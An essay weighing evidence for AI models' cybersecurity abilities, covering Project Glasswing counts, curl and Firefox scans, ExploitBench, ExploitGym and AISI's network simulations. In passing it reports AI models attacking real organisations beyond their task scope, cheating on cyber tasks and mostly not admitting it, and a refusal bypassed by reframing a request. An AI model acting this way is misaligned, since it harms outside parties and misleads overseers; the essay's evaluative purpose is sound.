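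Anthropic has published a ledger of the flaws it discloses. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reported that the ledger received its first update since May when the programme was nearly five months old. The accompanying dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), with counts up to November 2, covers flaws that Anthropic itself reports to the software's maintainers. It doesn't show what partners found in their own code, so readers can't use it to verify the partner total, however complete it becomes.

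Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic withholds the details and asks for trust, and found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched. The low patching figures in the May update come from the open-source scan. Anthropic gave no patching figures for the partners' ten thousand flaws, so his complaint about missing details applies even more strongly to them.

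Still, Anthropic is unlikely to have made the number up, because about 50 organisations know what they found and some of them would notice if the total were absurd. A reader can fairly conclude that partners found thousands of flaws that a person or a model rated as serious. But the update doesn't provide enough detail to show that people had confirmed ten thousand serious flaws.

### One flaw in curl

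Not everyone who tried Mythos Preview was impressed. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a free data transfer tool with over twenty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. The Linux Foundation offered him access to the model and he signed a contract, but weeks passed and he never got access. Somebody who already had the model scanned curl for him instead and sent a report, which he describes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

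The model had analysed 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg and his security team spent a few hours checking them. Three were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability, which the team rated as low severity.

Stenberg was amused by the word "confirmed" because the AI itself had done the confirming. Anyone who uses the word in a report should say whether a person, a test program or the model did the checking.

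Five findings are too few to measure a false positive rate, so one correct finding out of five is weak evidence against Cloudflare's praise for the model's accuracy. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true share of correct findings runs from below 1% to about 72%. The report also described about twenty bugs in all, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. In this scan, the model was better at finding bugs than at identifying which of them were security flaws.

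Firefox also has far more code than curl, which explains part of the gap between one flaw and 271. A program 100 times curl's size, with flaws at the same density, would contain about 100 for the model to find. Size doesn't explain why two thirds of Firefox's flaws were rated high, though the two teams may use different standards.

Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than the AI tools his project had already used. In the previous eight to ten months, tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He accepted that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, and that Mythos Preview may do much better on other software.

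How strongly his result counts against Mythos Preview depends on how many severe flaws curl still had. Suppose a much better model would find each remaining flaw with probability 0.8, and a model no better than the earlier tools would find each with probability 0.2. If no severe flaws remained, neither model would find any, so the result can't show which kind of model Mythos Preview is. If one remained, the better model would miss it with probability 0.2 and the ordinary one with probability 0.8, so the result is 4 times as likely if Mythos Preview is the ordinary kind. If three remained, the probabilities of missing them all would be 0.008 and 0.512, so the result is 64 times as likely if it is the ordinary kind.

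No one knows which of these cases is right, but curl's list of published vulnerabilities should help in time. If other people later report severe flaws that were already in the code the model scanned, the model missed them.

Heavy testing alone doesn't make curl a poor place to measure the model's improvement, though defenders of the model can argue that it leaves little to find, and the scan report itself predicted that finding anything in curl's most used parts was unlikely. Anthropic chose Firefox for its experiments because it considers the browser one of the best-tested and most secure open-source projects in the world, and the model still found hundreds of flaws there. A more important difference may be that several AI tools had been searching curl for most of a year, while Mozilla's work with Opus 4.6 had begun only in February. Mozilla's engineers also spent weeks adapting their harness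 to Firefox, while curl got one scan from somebody outside the project.

Stenberg's result is therefore weak evidence that Mythos Preview is no better than other models, but a stronger reason to be careful with large counts from code that no AI tool had searched before. He expects that any such project would find a huge number of flaws with Mythos Preview, and with many other models too. A count from code that earlier AI tools had searched thoroughly would be much more informative about what a new model adds. Anthropic may well have benefited from the excitement as marketing, but that doesn't show whether its claims are true.

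Stenberg isn't completely disinterested either, since a short list of flaws makes curl look good, just as a long one made Firefox look bad. But he published the full scan report on July 2, so anyone who doubts his team's verdict on the five findings can examine them.

### Why flaws are easier to check than most results

Anthropic's reports to Mozilla about Opus 4.6's findings included a short test case, a detailed proof of concept (a demonstration that the flaw is real) and a suggested patch. Mozilla says in *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* that the test cases let its security team reproduce each problem quickly. An outsider with a published test case can do the same by running it on the old version of Firefox, which should crash, and then on the new version, which should not. The result doesn't depend on whether the outsider trusts Anthropic or has invested in it.

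Few other results of partner testing can be checked this way. In its May update, for example, Anthropic says that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The update doesn't name the bank. Even if it did, an outsider would need to know how many honest transfers the model wrongly flagged that week, and whether the bank's usual controls would have caught the fraud anyway. Even the bank can't test the second point, because it can't rerun the event without the model.

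The same update says that Oracle is finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before, but doesn't give the earlier rate. A reader could at least look through Oracle's later patches for signs of the speedup, but there is no public record to check for the bank.

If a bank wanted outsiders to believe its claims about the model, it could run the model on a past year's transfers without including which ones had turned out to be fraudulent. It could then publish how many frauds the model caught, how many it missed and how many legitimate payments it would have stopped, next to the same figures for the bank's existing system.

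## Whether the result is due to the model

A well-checked count shows that the flaws are real, but it doesn't explain why the team found so many. A partner that gets a new model may also build a better harness, buy more computing power or assign more engineers. Mozilla, for example, changed both its model and its harness between its two Firefox counts. If an older model would have found the same flaws under the same conditions, the count is a reason to copy the partner's methods, but not to pay for the new model.

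### A fair comparison

To isolate the model's contribution, a team would change only the model. The team would run the old and new models on identical copies of the code, with the same harness and budget, and repeat each test several times because results vary between runs. People who didn't know which model had produced each finding would then check the findings.

The models need separate copies of the code because, if they shared one, the model tested second would find the easy flaws already fixed. Blind checking matters because an engineer who expects more from the new model may spend an hour on one of its doubtful reports and dismiss a similar report from the old model in a minute. An automatic check, such as running the exploit to see if it works, avoids this problem.

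"The same budget" can mean the same number of steps, tokens, hours or dollars. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much per token as Anthropic's Opus models, so a test that gives both the same number of tokens spends about five times as much on Mythos Preview. The harness is also hard to equalise, since it may suit the model it was designed for. Using a simple harness for every model is best for comparing the models themselves, but a buyer may care more about how each performs in the harness that suits it best.

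Sometimes an improvement depends on having both the new model and the new harness. Suppose an old model in an old harness finds 20 flaws, and a new model in a new harness finds 240. The old model finds 25 in the new harness, and the new model finds 30 in the old one. The new harness alone therefore adds 5 flaws to the count and the new model alone adds 10, but together they add 220. Discovering this requires running all four combinations, but partners usually report only the result for the new model in the new harness.

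### Cloudflare and Cisco

Cloudflare ran other frontier models through the same harness as Mythos Preview, and those models found "a fair number" of the same bugs. They typically identified an interesting bug and explained well why it mattered, but stopped without establishing whether an attacker could use it. Mythos Preview could link several minor bugs into one serious exploit. It also wrote and ran code to prove that a suspected flaw was real, and revised its theory when the code failed.

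Cloudflare's comparison with other models is close to the right experiment, but Cloudflare doesn't name those models or give any counts or budgets. It says a like-for-like comparison is difficult because Mythos Preview does a different kind of work. It had also used Mythos Preview to adapt its harness to that model's strengths, which put the others at a disadvantage.

Safeguards may explain part of the difference too. Cloudflare's version of Mythos Preview lacked the extra safeguards on generally available models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT‑5.5. A model that stops before writing an exploit may be unable or unwilling to write one, and Cloudflare doesn't say whether it ruled out refusals. Even Mythos Preview once confirmed several serious memory bugs and then refused to write a demonstration exploit until Cloudflare framed the request differently.

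These problems weaken the evidence that only Mythos Preview could build the exploits, but not the evidence that other models could find many of the bugs, because those models found them despite the disadvantages.

Cisco reported scanning 1.8 billion lines of code in eight weeks with a false positive rate under 3%. It tested its harness with six frontier models and concluded that "the model is the accelerant; the harness is the engine". flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) treats this as proof that the results don't depend on Mythos Preview.

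Cisco's post doesn't show whether the result is due to the model, because it includes no results by model and doesn't name the six models its harness works with. A harness can work with six models even if one of them finds ten times as many flaws as another. The false positive rate doesn't show how the models differ either, because Cisco uses both AI and human experts to validate each finding. A model that produces more false positives could end up with the same final rate after more checking. Cisco also doesn't say how many flaws it found. However, it has published the specification for its harness, so another company could build it and compare models itself.

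### XBOW's benchmark

XBOW sells automated penetration tests of live websites, and Anthropic invited it to try Mythos Preview early. Its report, *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026), is the best comparison from a company with early access. XBOW takes open-source web applications with known flaws, freezes them at the vulnerable version, and gives each model up to 80 actions, such as running a script. The model passes only if XBOW's system can validate a way to exploit the flaw.

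Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. The practical value depends on how many flaws Opus 4.6 missed. If Opus 4.6 missed 50 out of 100, Mythos Preview would find 21 more. If it missed only 10, Mythos Preview would find about 4 more. The difference between Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 was smaller.

Ziegler also compares the models by token use and odds of success. Mythos Preview's lead is much clearer in this comparison, but odds magnify differences between high scores. For example, a rise from 90% to 95% takes the odds from 9 to 19. When XBOW compared the models at equal cost, Mythos Preview wasn't the best. In its May update, Anthropic quoted XBOW's praise for the model's "absolutely unprecedented precision" per token but left out the finding about cost.

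XBOW also has an interest in the answer. It found that removing access to the live website hurt the models more than removing the source code, and its product provides that access. The known flaws may also have appeared in the models' training data. But XBOW's report is more believable because it includes specific, unflattering results. When XBOW asked models whether a script was safe to run against a customer's site, Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time and Opus 4.6 81.2%. The much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.1%, although XBOW had tuned the prompts for it.

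### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

Two academic benchmarks from May test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known bugs in Chrome's V8 engine and gave them the patch for each. The models used the same simple harness and had three attempts per bug, each with up to 300 turns (a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool). A program checked 16 stages of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's code. It used new random secrets each time, so a model couldn't pass by repeating an old answer.

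Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 bugs. The eight public models didn't manage this on any.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 past vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. For each one, the model had an input that triggers the flaw and two hours to build an exploit. The standard defences were switched off in the main test.

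| Model | ExploitBench: some control inside V8's sandbox (of 41) | ExploitBench: ran its own code (of 41) | ExploitBench: average cost per attempt | ExploitGym: working exploits (of 898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 18 | $204 | 157 |
| GPT‑5.5 | 13 | 0 | $51 | 120 |
| GPT‑5.4 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 15 |
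| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 0 | $28 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 0 | $30 | 7 |
| GLM‑5.1 | 3 | 0 | $6 | 4 |

Lee and Brumley also changed the harness while keeping the model the same. One version coached the model, for example by telling it to continue when it stopped early. Coaching increased the number of bugs on which GPT‑5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox from 13 to 22, but cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's number from 16 to 8. GPT‑5.5 reached 20 in OpenAI's own Codex harness, where it also ran its own code on one bug. These changes had a large effect on scores in the middle stages, but they didn't bring any other model close to Mythos Preview's 18 full exploits. More turns probably wouldn't have helped much either, because the public models often got stuck well before the limit.

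In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT‑5.5 was only about 30%, and GPT‑5.5 built more kernel exploits, 22 to 12. The gap may be smaller for several reasons. With the defences off, models didn't have to escape V8's sandbox, the step where GPT‑5.5 and three of the other public models usually got stuck in ExploitBench. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran in their developers' own harnesses, so the results compare combinations of model and harness. The time limit may also have lowered Mythos Preview's score, since it averaged 102 minutes per task, compared with 70 for GPT‑5.5.

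Claude Opus 4.7's score may not reflect its ability. It built fewer exploits than the older Opus 4.6, but it spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. It may have given up or refused, even though Wang and colleagues tested with safeguards disabled.

Anthropic says it supported the development of both benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic's researchers, reports that the company ran the Claude models on ExploitBench itself and sent the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. Anthropic also ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 trials for ExploitGym. Lee and Brumley published transcripts only for the public models, so outsiders can't check how Mythos Preview got its exploits.

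Anthropic's involvement is a reason for some caution, but it probably didn't determine the ranking. ExploitBench checks results automatically, which leaves little room for generous marking. Academics designed ExploitGym, and its authors include employees of OpenAI, which had no commercial reason to exaggerate the success of a competitor's model.

### The dispute over AISLE's small models

Soon after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the advantage in AI security comes from "the system, not the model". Fort founded AISLE, which sells such a system. He tested small, cheap models, most with freely downloadable weights, on code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

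All eight models detected a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One of them cost $0.11 per million tokens, less than a hundredth of what Mythos Preview costs. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fully identified the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, and another model, Qwen3 32B, described the code as "robust".

Critics objected that Fort had done the hardest part for the models. Mythos Preview had to find the flaws in a large body of code, while Fort gave his models the relevant function, often with a hint about what to consider. Fort acknowledged this and described his results as an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, but he replied that a good harness breaks code into small pieces anyway.

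The security company Semgrep ran a harder version of the test, described in its *Needles and haystacks*. It gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT‑5.4, a whole file and asked them to find the vulnerability, running each model eight times. Semgrep's *Mythos* cites the experiment as evidence that few models can find these flaws without very strong hints. Semgrep sells security tools too, but its test is closer to a real search than Fort's.

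Fort's original test also didn't measure false positives, so a model that calls every function vulnerable would have scored perfectly. When a reader raised this problem, Fort ran six of the models three times each on both the flawed and the patched FreeBSD code. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the patched code. Commenters on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* focused on the false positives.

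An alarm from these models therefore had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If one function in 1,000 has a flaw, then at these rates the models would report the real flaw along with about 666 false ones. An engineer who spent ten minutes on each false alarm would need 111 hours to dismiss them, and that time would cost far more than the tokens.

Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. But a model that wrongly flagged patched code half the time would still get three such runs right one time in eight. Fort concluded that the false alarms show why the surrounding system matters, since it has to filter them out. This is reasonable, but it means the small models' results alone don't show that they could replace Mythos Preview.

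Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many false alarms Mythos Preview raised before filtering. Anthropic partly answered this in May by reporting that 90.6% of the 1,752 serious open-source findings people had checked were real. But it published no such figure for another model on the same projects, so it's still unclear how much better Mythos Preview is.

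The critics also mentioned AISLE's commercial interest, and a commenter on *Against Credulous AI Hype* wrote that its whole business depends on harnesses mattering more than frontier models. Another commenter defended the company by citing its record of finding flaws in heavily tested software. Fort counts more than 180 CVEs across over 30 projects. This record is better evidence than his experiment with isolated functions because nobody had told AISLE where to look. It shows that a good system didn't need Mythos Preview to find serious flaws. But AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its record doesn't show that small models are enough.

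Others have since reproduced some of Anthropic's examples. Vidoc Security claims to have reproduced or made meaningful progress on several with public models. Finding a flaw is much easier once Anthropic has announced which program it is in, so new discoveries are more convincing than reproductions. Flyingpenguin cites Niels Provos, who introduced the OpenBSD flaw in 1998 and who used Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open model GLM‑5.1 in his own harness to find both that flaw and previously unknown ones.

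### Finding flaws, building exploits and doing either cheaply

The evidence still supports the claim that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at building exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the scores come from developers' own reports and were produced with different harnesses.

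The size of the advantage varies with the target. *Against Credulous AI Hype* objects that Anthropic tested exploits on a copy of Firefox without some important defences, and that Mythos Preview's success rate fell from 72% to 4.4% when Anthropic removed two bugs the model had relied on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* quotes a warning that success against Chrome doesn't guarantee success against web applications.

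The evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws is much weaker. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was hard enough to separate the best models. It found that 21 organisations reported 262% more high and critical vulnerabilities in May than in a typical month of 2025, but they may also have spent much more on looking for them. Anthropic accepted in May that many public models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. XBOW's result suggests a real improvement, but its test also required a way to exploit each flaw, so it doesn't measure finding alone.

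Claims that Mythos Preview is worse than its rivals need the same scrutiny. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, it came 15th of 17 at finding a kind of web flaw that lets users see other people's records. But the harness and the checking differed as well as the model. Mythos Preview ran inside a product set up to look for many kinds of flaw, and Semgrep used an AI judge to check Mythos Preview's findings and exact matching to check the others'.

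Little evidence supports the claim that Mythos Preview finds ordinary flaws more cheaply than other models. Semgrep notes that running a model ten times can still make financial sense if the model costs a tenth as much and its false positive rate is acceptable. XBOW likewise suggests that giving GPT‑5.5 more time is often the better choice.

For difficult exploits, however, a cheaper model saves no money if it never succeeds. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview's 123 attempts cost about $25,000, or about $1,400 for each of the 18 bugs it fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these bugs.

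## How government and independent evaluations compare

In April 2026, the UK institute AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview access to a simulated company network and told it to take over the whole network. The simulation, called The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

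Few partner reports compare a new model with older ones. AISI can do so because it has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023.

AISI doesn't state how far Mythos Preview got in its seven unfinished attempts, but the averages give an estimate. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make about 220 steps, and the three complete attacks account for 96 of them, so the unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. Mythos Preview usually got stuck not much further along than the older model, but sometimes it completed the attack. Those complete attacks matter most to a company worried about a persistent attacker, because the attacker needs only one.

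AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a second simulation focused on industrial systems, in three of ten. The April version had never finished Cooling Tower, but it had got stuck on the ordinary IT parts, so its failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

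The earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at The Last Ones, and the later version succeeded in six of ten. If both versions were equally good, chance would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The rise is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself, although the first completion of Cooling Tower makes an improvement more likely. Two partners who tested "Mythos Preview" a month apart may therefore have used models of different strength.

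GPT‑5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview have the same score. Epoch AI mentions sceptics who cited such ties on a range of cyber benchmarks to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated. However, Mythos Preview scored far higher than GPT‑5.5 on ExploitBench. These results are compatible, because taking over a weakly defended network and writing a browser exploit require different skills. AISI had found by 2024 that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity.

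### What the simulation leaves out

The networks in these tests had no active defenders and lacked security tools that companies often have. The models also faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI couldn't say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The missing alarms make a large difference to what a 30% success rate means. An attacker who can retry forever will almost certainly get in eventually. But suppose that each failed attempt has a 50% chance of alerting a defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of ever succeeding falls to about 46%, and it would fall further if defenders sometimes stopped an attack that was about to succeed. (The 50% is only illustrative.)

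A partner that lets a model attack the partner's own network can test it against real defenders and the clutter of a working system. The partner also has good reasons not to disclose which attacks succeeded, so the most realistic tests are probably among the least likely to be published.

AISI also estimates time horizons for short cyber tasks, meaning the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it calculated that this length had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI can't tell by how much, because its set contains only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

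The model did this with at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI keeps this small limit fixed so that it can compare new models with old ones, but this makes the results a somewhat less accurate measure of what a determined user could achieve. In the April network attacks, which allowed 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. Partners searching real software can use as many tokens as they like, and they are unlikely to run out of flaws as quickly as AISI ran out of tasks.

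AISI used METR's results on software tasks to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months, which is close to its own figure for cyber tasks. This agreement is reassuring because the two sets of tasks are different. But both organisations compare models with the time human experts take, so any error from this method would affect both figures.

### A hardened network in December

AISI dealt with some of these objections by building Zero Energy, a harder simulation of a fictional company doing sensitive research. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) says the network has no deliberately planted route to compromise. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists defences that include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. The model had to recover a scrambled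 version of the research administrator's password.

| Model | Successful attempts, of those that ran to completion | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT‑6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

These differences are far too large to be due to luck, and they are more persuasive because AISI didn't expect them. It had predicted that no public model would complete Zero Energy in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the target.

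News coverage can still distort the results of a careful test. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that GPT‑6.2 Astra took just over five hours. That was the fastest of the 12 attempts, and the median attempt took about three times as long.

AISI listed many conditions that made the attack easier. Nobody was watching the network, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects passwords. The software lacked the latest patches. The network was small, had no real users and didn't use cloud services, which most companies now rely on.

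AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This makes sense if it refers to the models' ability, since better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance might have brought out more. But 12 out of 12 shouldn't be treated as a minimum success rate against real companies. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test didn't prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He did think it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided, given the security practices his organisation commonly sees. That opinion depends on knowledge of real companies that a simulation can't supply.

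AISI isn't completely separate from partner firms either. SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, and the firm's chief technology officer had praised GPT‑5.6‑Cyber in an OpenAI announcement in August. The connection probably had little effect on the result, because a model either recovers the password data or doesn't, and one of the OpenAI models failed every time.

### Questions that partners rarely ask

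A firm that gets early access to a model mostly wants to know whether it is useful, while a government institute can study things that no customer has asked about. In September, for example, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) described the model acting outside the scope of its assigned task, a behavior that partners rarely measure.

AISI has also tested how far open models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. It found that two recent open models, GLM‑5.2 and DeepSeek V4‑Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The size of this gap may be more useful than another vulnerability count to a company deciding how urgently to respond to a partner's report, because it gives a rough idea of when attackers will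 have a similar model that nobody can monitor or withdraw.

When governments use the models themselves, their reports have the same weaknesses as any partner's. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots in government systems (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The word "possible" suggests that people may not have checked them all, and the number deserves no more weight than if a partner such as a bank had reported it.

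### CAISI's evaluations are mostly out of sight

CAISI, the US institute, appears to have very good access. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI has new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. It has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers also give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards. The new agreements allow testing in classified environments.

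Few of the results are public. AISI's blog lists three joint evaluations with CAISI or its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. They cover an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both from late 2024, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model assessed this summer. The institutes found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cybersecurity.

CAISI's silence about a model is almost uninformative, because CAISI may have found nothing unusual or something too sensitive to publish. A developer's statement that CAISI tested its model is almost no evidence for or against any claim about the model's abilities, because it doesn't include the results. OpenAI's mention of both institutes when it described GPT‑5.4‑Cyber is an example.

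CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in the success of American companies. Finding that a Chinese model is behind fits that interest, but finding an American model dangerous might not. Nobody has shown that this interest affects what CAISI publishes, and AISI's participation makes the Kimi K3 result more believable. But readers see only a small part of more than 40 evaluations and can't tell how CAISI chose it.

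### Access that a government can interrupt

AISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers, and in September this arrangement looked unreliable. Anthropic had already launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, saying the model was available only to a set of US organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but pointed out that AISI had tested GPT‑6 Astra before release.

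On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the UK's AISI until US officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* relays the explanation that the administration wanted to secure US systems before the models went to American partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. ITPro linked the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT‑6 Sol and GPT‑6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier.

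The Trump administration soon dropped the request, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) and based on an October 11 story in the Telegraph. The next day Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't name all of them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that when asked whether the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

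AISI has since tested at least one important model before release. Diario TI reports that AISI ran GPT‑6.2 Astra through Zero Energy between November 10 and 13, shortly before OpenAI launched the model. It is less clear whether Anthropic has resumed full cooperation. AISI's blog listed no evaluation of Mythos 5.1 by late October, and when AISI published the Zero Energy results in December, it was still only planning to test other companies' models.

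Anthropic's partners might keep quiet because their results were poor, but AISI had no results for Mythos 5.1 to hide, so the missing evaluation isn't evidence that the model is weak. However, if governments restrict models because they seem unusually capable, the strongest models are the most likely to go untested abroad, and AISI's published record will tend to understate how far the best models have advanced.

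AISI also has interests of its own. Britain has no major AI developer, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promoted the institute internationally as a leader in AI safety. An institute in that position benefits from good relations with developers, which could lead it to understate risks, but it also gets more attention when its findings are alarming, which could lead it to overstate them. Both motives are weaker than an investor's, and AISI's detailed caveats make it easier for readers to notice if it overstates a result.

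### One model and three time horizons

METR's time horizons for GPT‑5.6 Sol best illustrate why a tester should disclose how it scored a model. METR's figure was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

The largest of these figures is about 25 times the smallest. If time horizons double every 4.2 months, that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress. METR could have published any one of the three without saying anything false, and readers would have formed very different ideas of the model depending on which it chose.

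Which figure to use depends on the question. The 11-hour figure is the relevant one for someone who wants to delegate honest work, because a cheated result is useless to them. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, excluding the cheated attempts makes it look better by discarding the tasks it finds hardest. Counting cheating as success is an even worse way to measure how long a task the model can do. However, the cheating does show some skill, which is worrying if the question is what the model might do in an attack.

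GPT‑5.6 Sol wasn't unusual. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five frontier models on cyber tasks in July. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked. Testers therefore have to read the logs rather than rely on asking a model how it got its answer.

Partners have the same problem whenever they count finished tasks. Mozilla can tell that a flaw was real because its engineers had to fix it. Before a firm says a model did several weeks' work in a day, it needs to check how the model did it, but executives' statements almost never mention such a check.

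METR could examine the model's reasoning because OpenAI supplied it. METR can't require OpenAI to be as open next time, so even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer needs that developer's goodwill. Academics who test publicly available models don't have this problem, but they can't test restricted models without help, as ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed.

### Independent testers make mistakes too

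A tester without commercial ties can still run a bad test. AISI's own review missed a misconfigured router in its Zero Energy test. The error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside, although they still had no passwords. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's acknowledgement that the models started "from a position of assumed compromise" by accident.

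Because the network was misconfigured, AISI can claim only that the Astra models took it over from a position partly inside, not that they broke into a hardened network from outside. If GPT‑5.6 Sol, the older model, ran on the same misconfigured network, the comparison between the models is still fair, because it had the same head start and failed. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

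Other mistakes this year had consequences outside the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. A misconfiguration had left a third party's testing environment connected to the internet.

In August, AISI disclosed an incident of its own. It had given agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents used it to act against real people and organisations. The model involved was Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring evaluations as they run. The institute also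 reconsidered how it designs evaluations. It had resumed most testing by October 1.

Errors like these can make a score misleading as well as harm the victims. An agent with internet access might look up the solution to a task instead of working it out, and one that escapes from a test may be solving a different problem from the one the tester intended. A report should therefore include what the model could access during the test and whether the tester confirmed this afterwards.

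AISI's willingness to publish its errors counts in its favour. It disclosed the router problem alongside its own headline result, whereas a hostile blogger had to point out that Palo Alto Networks' count of CVEs didn't match its public advisories. Disclosing an error lets readers correct for it, and a tester that never reports any has probably not looked very hard.

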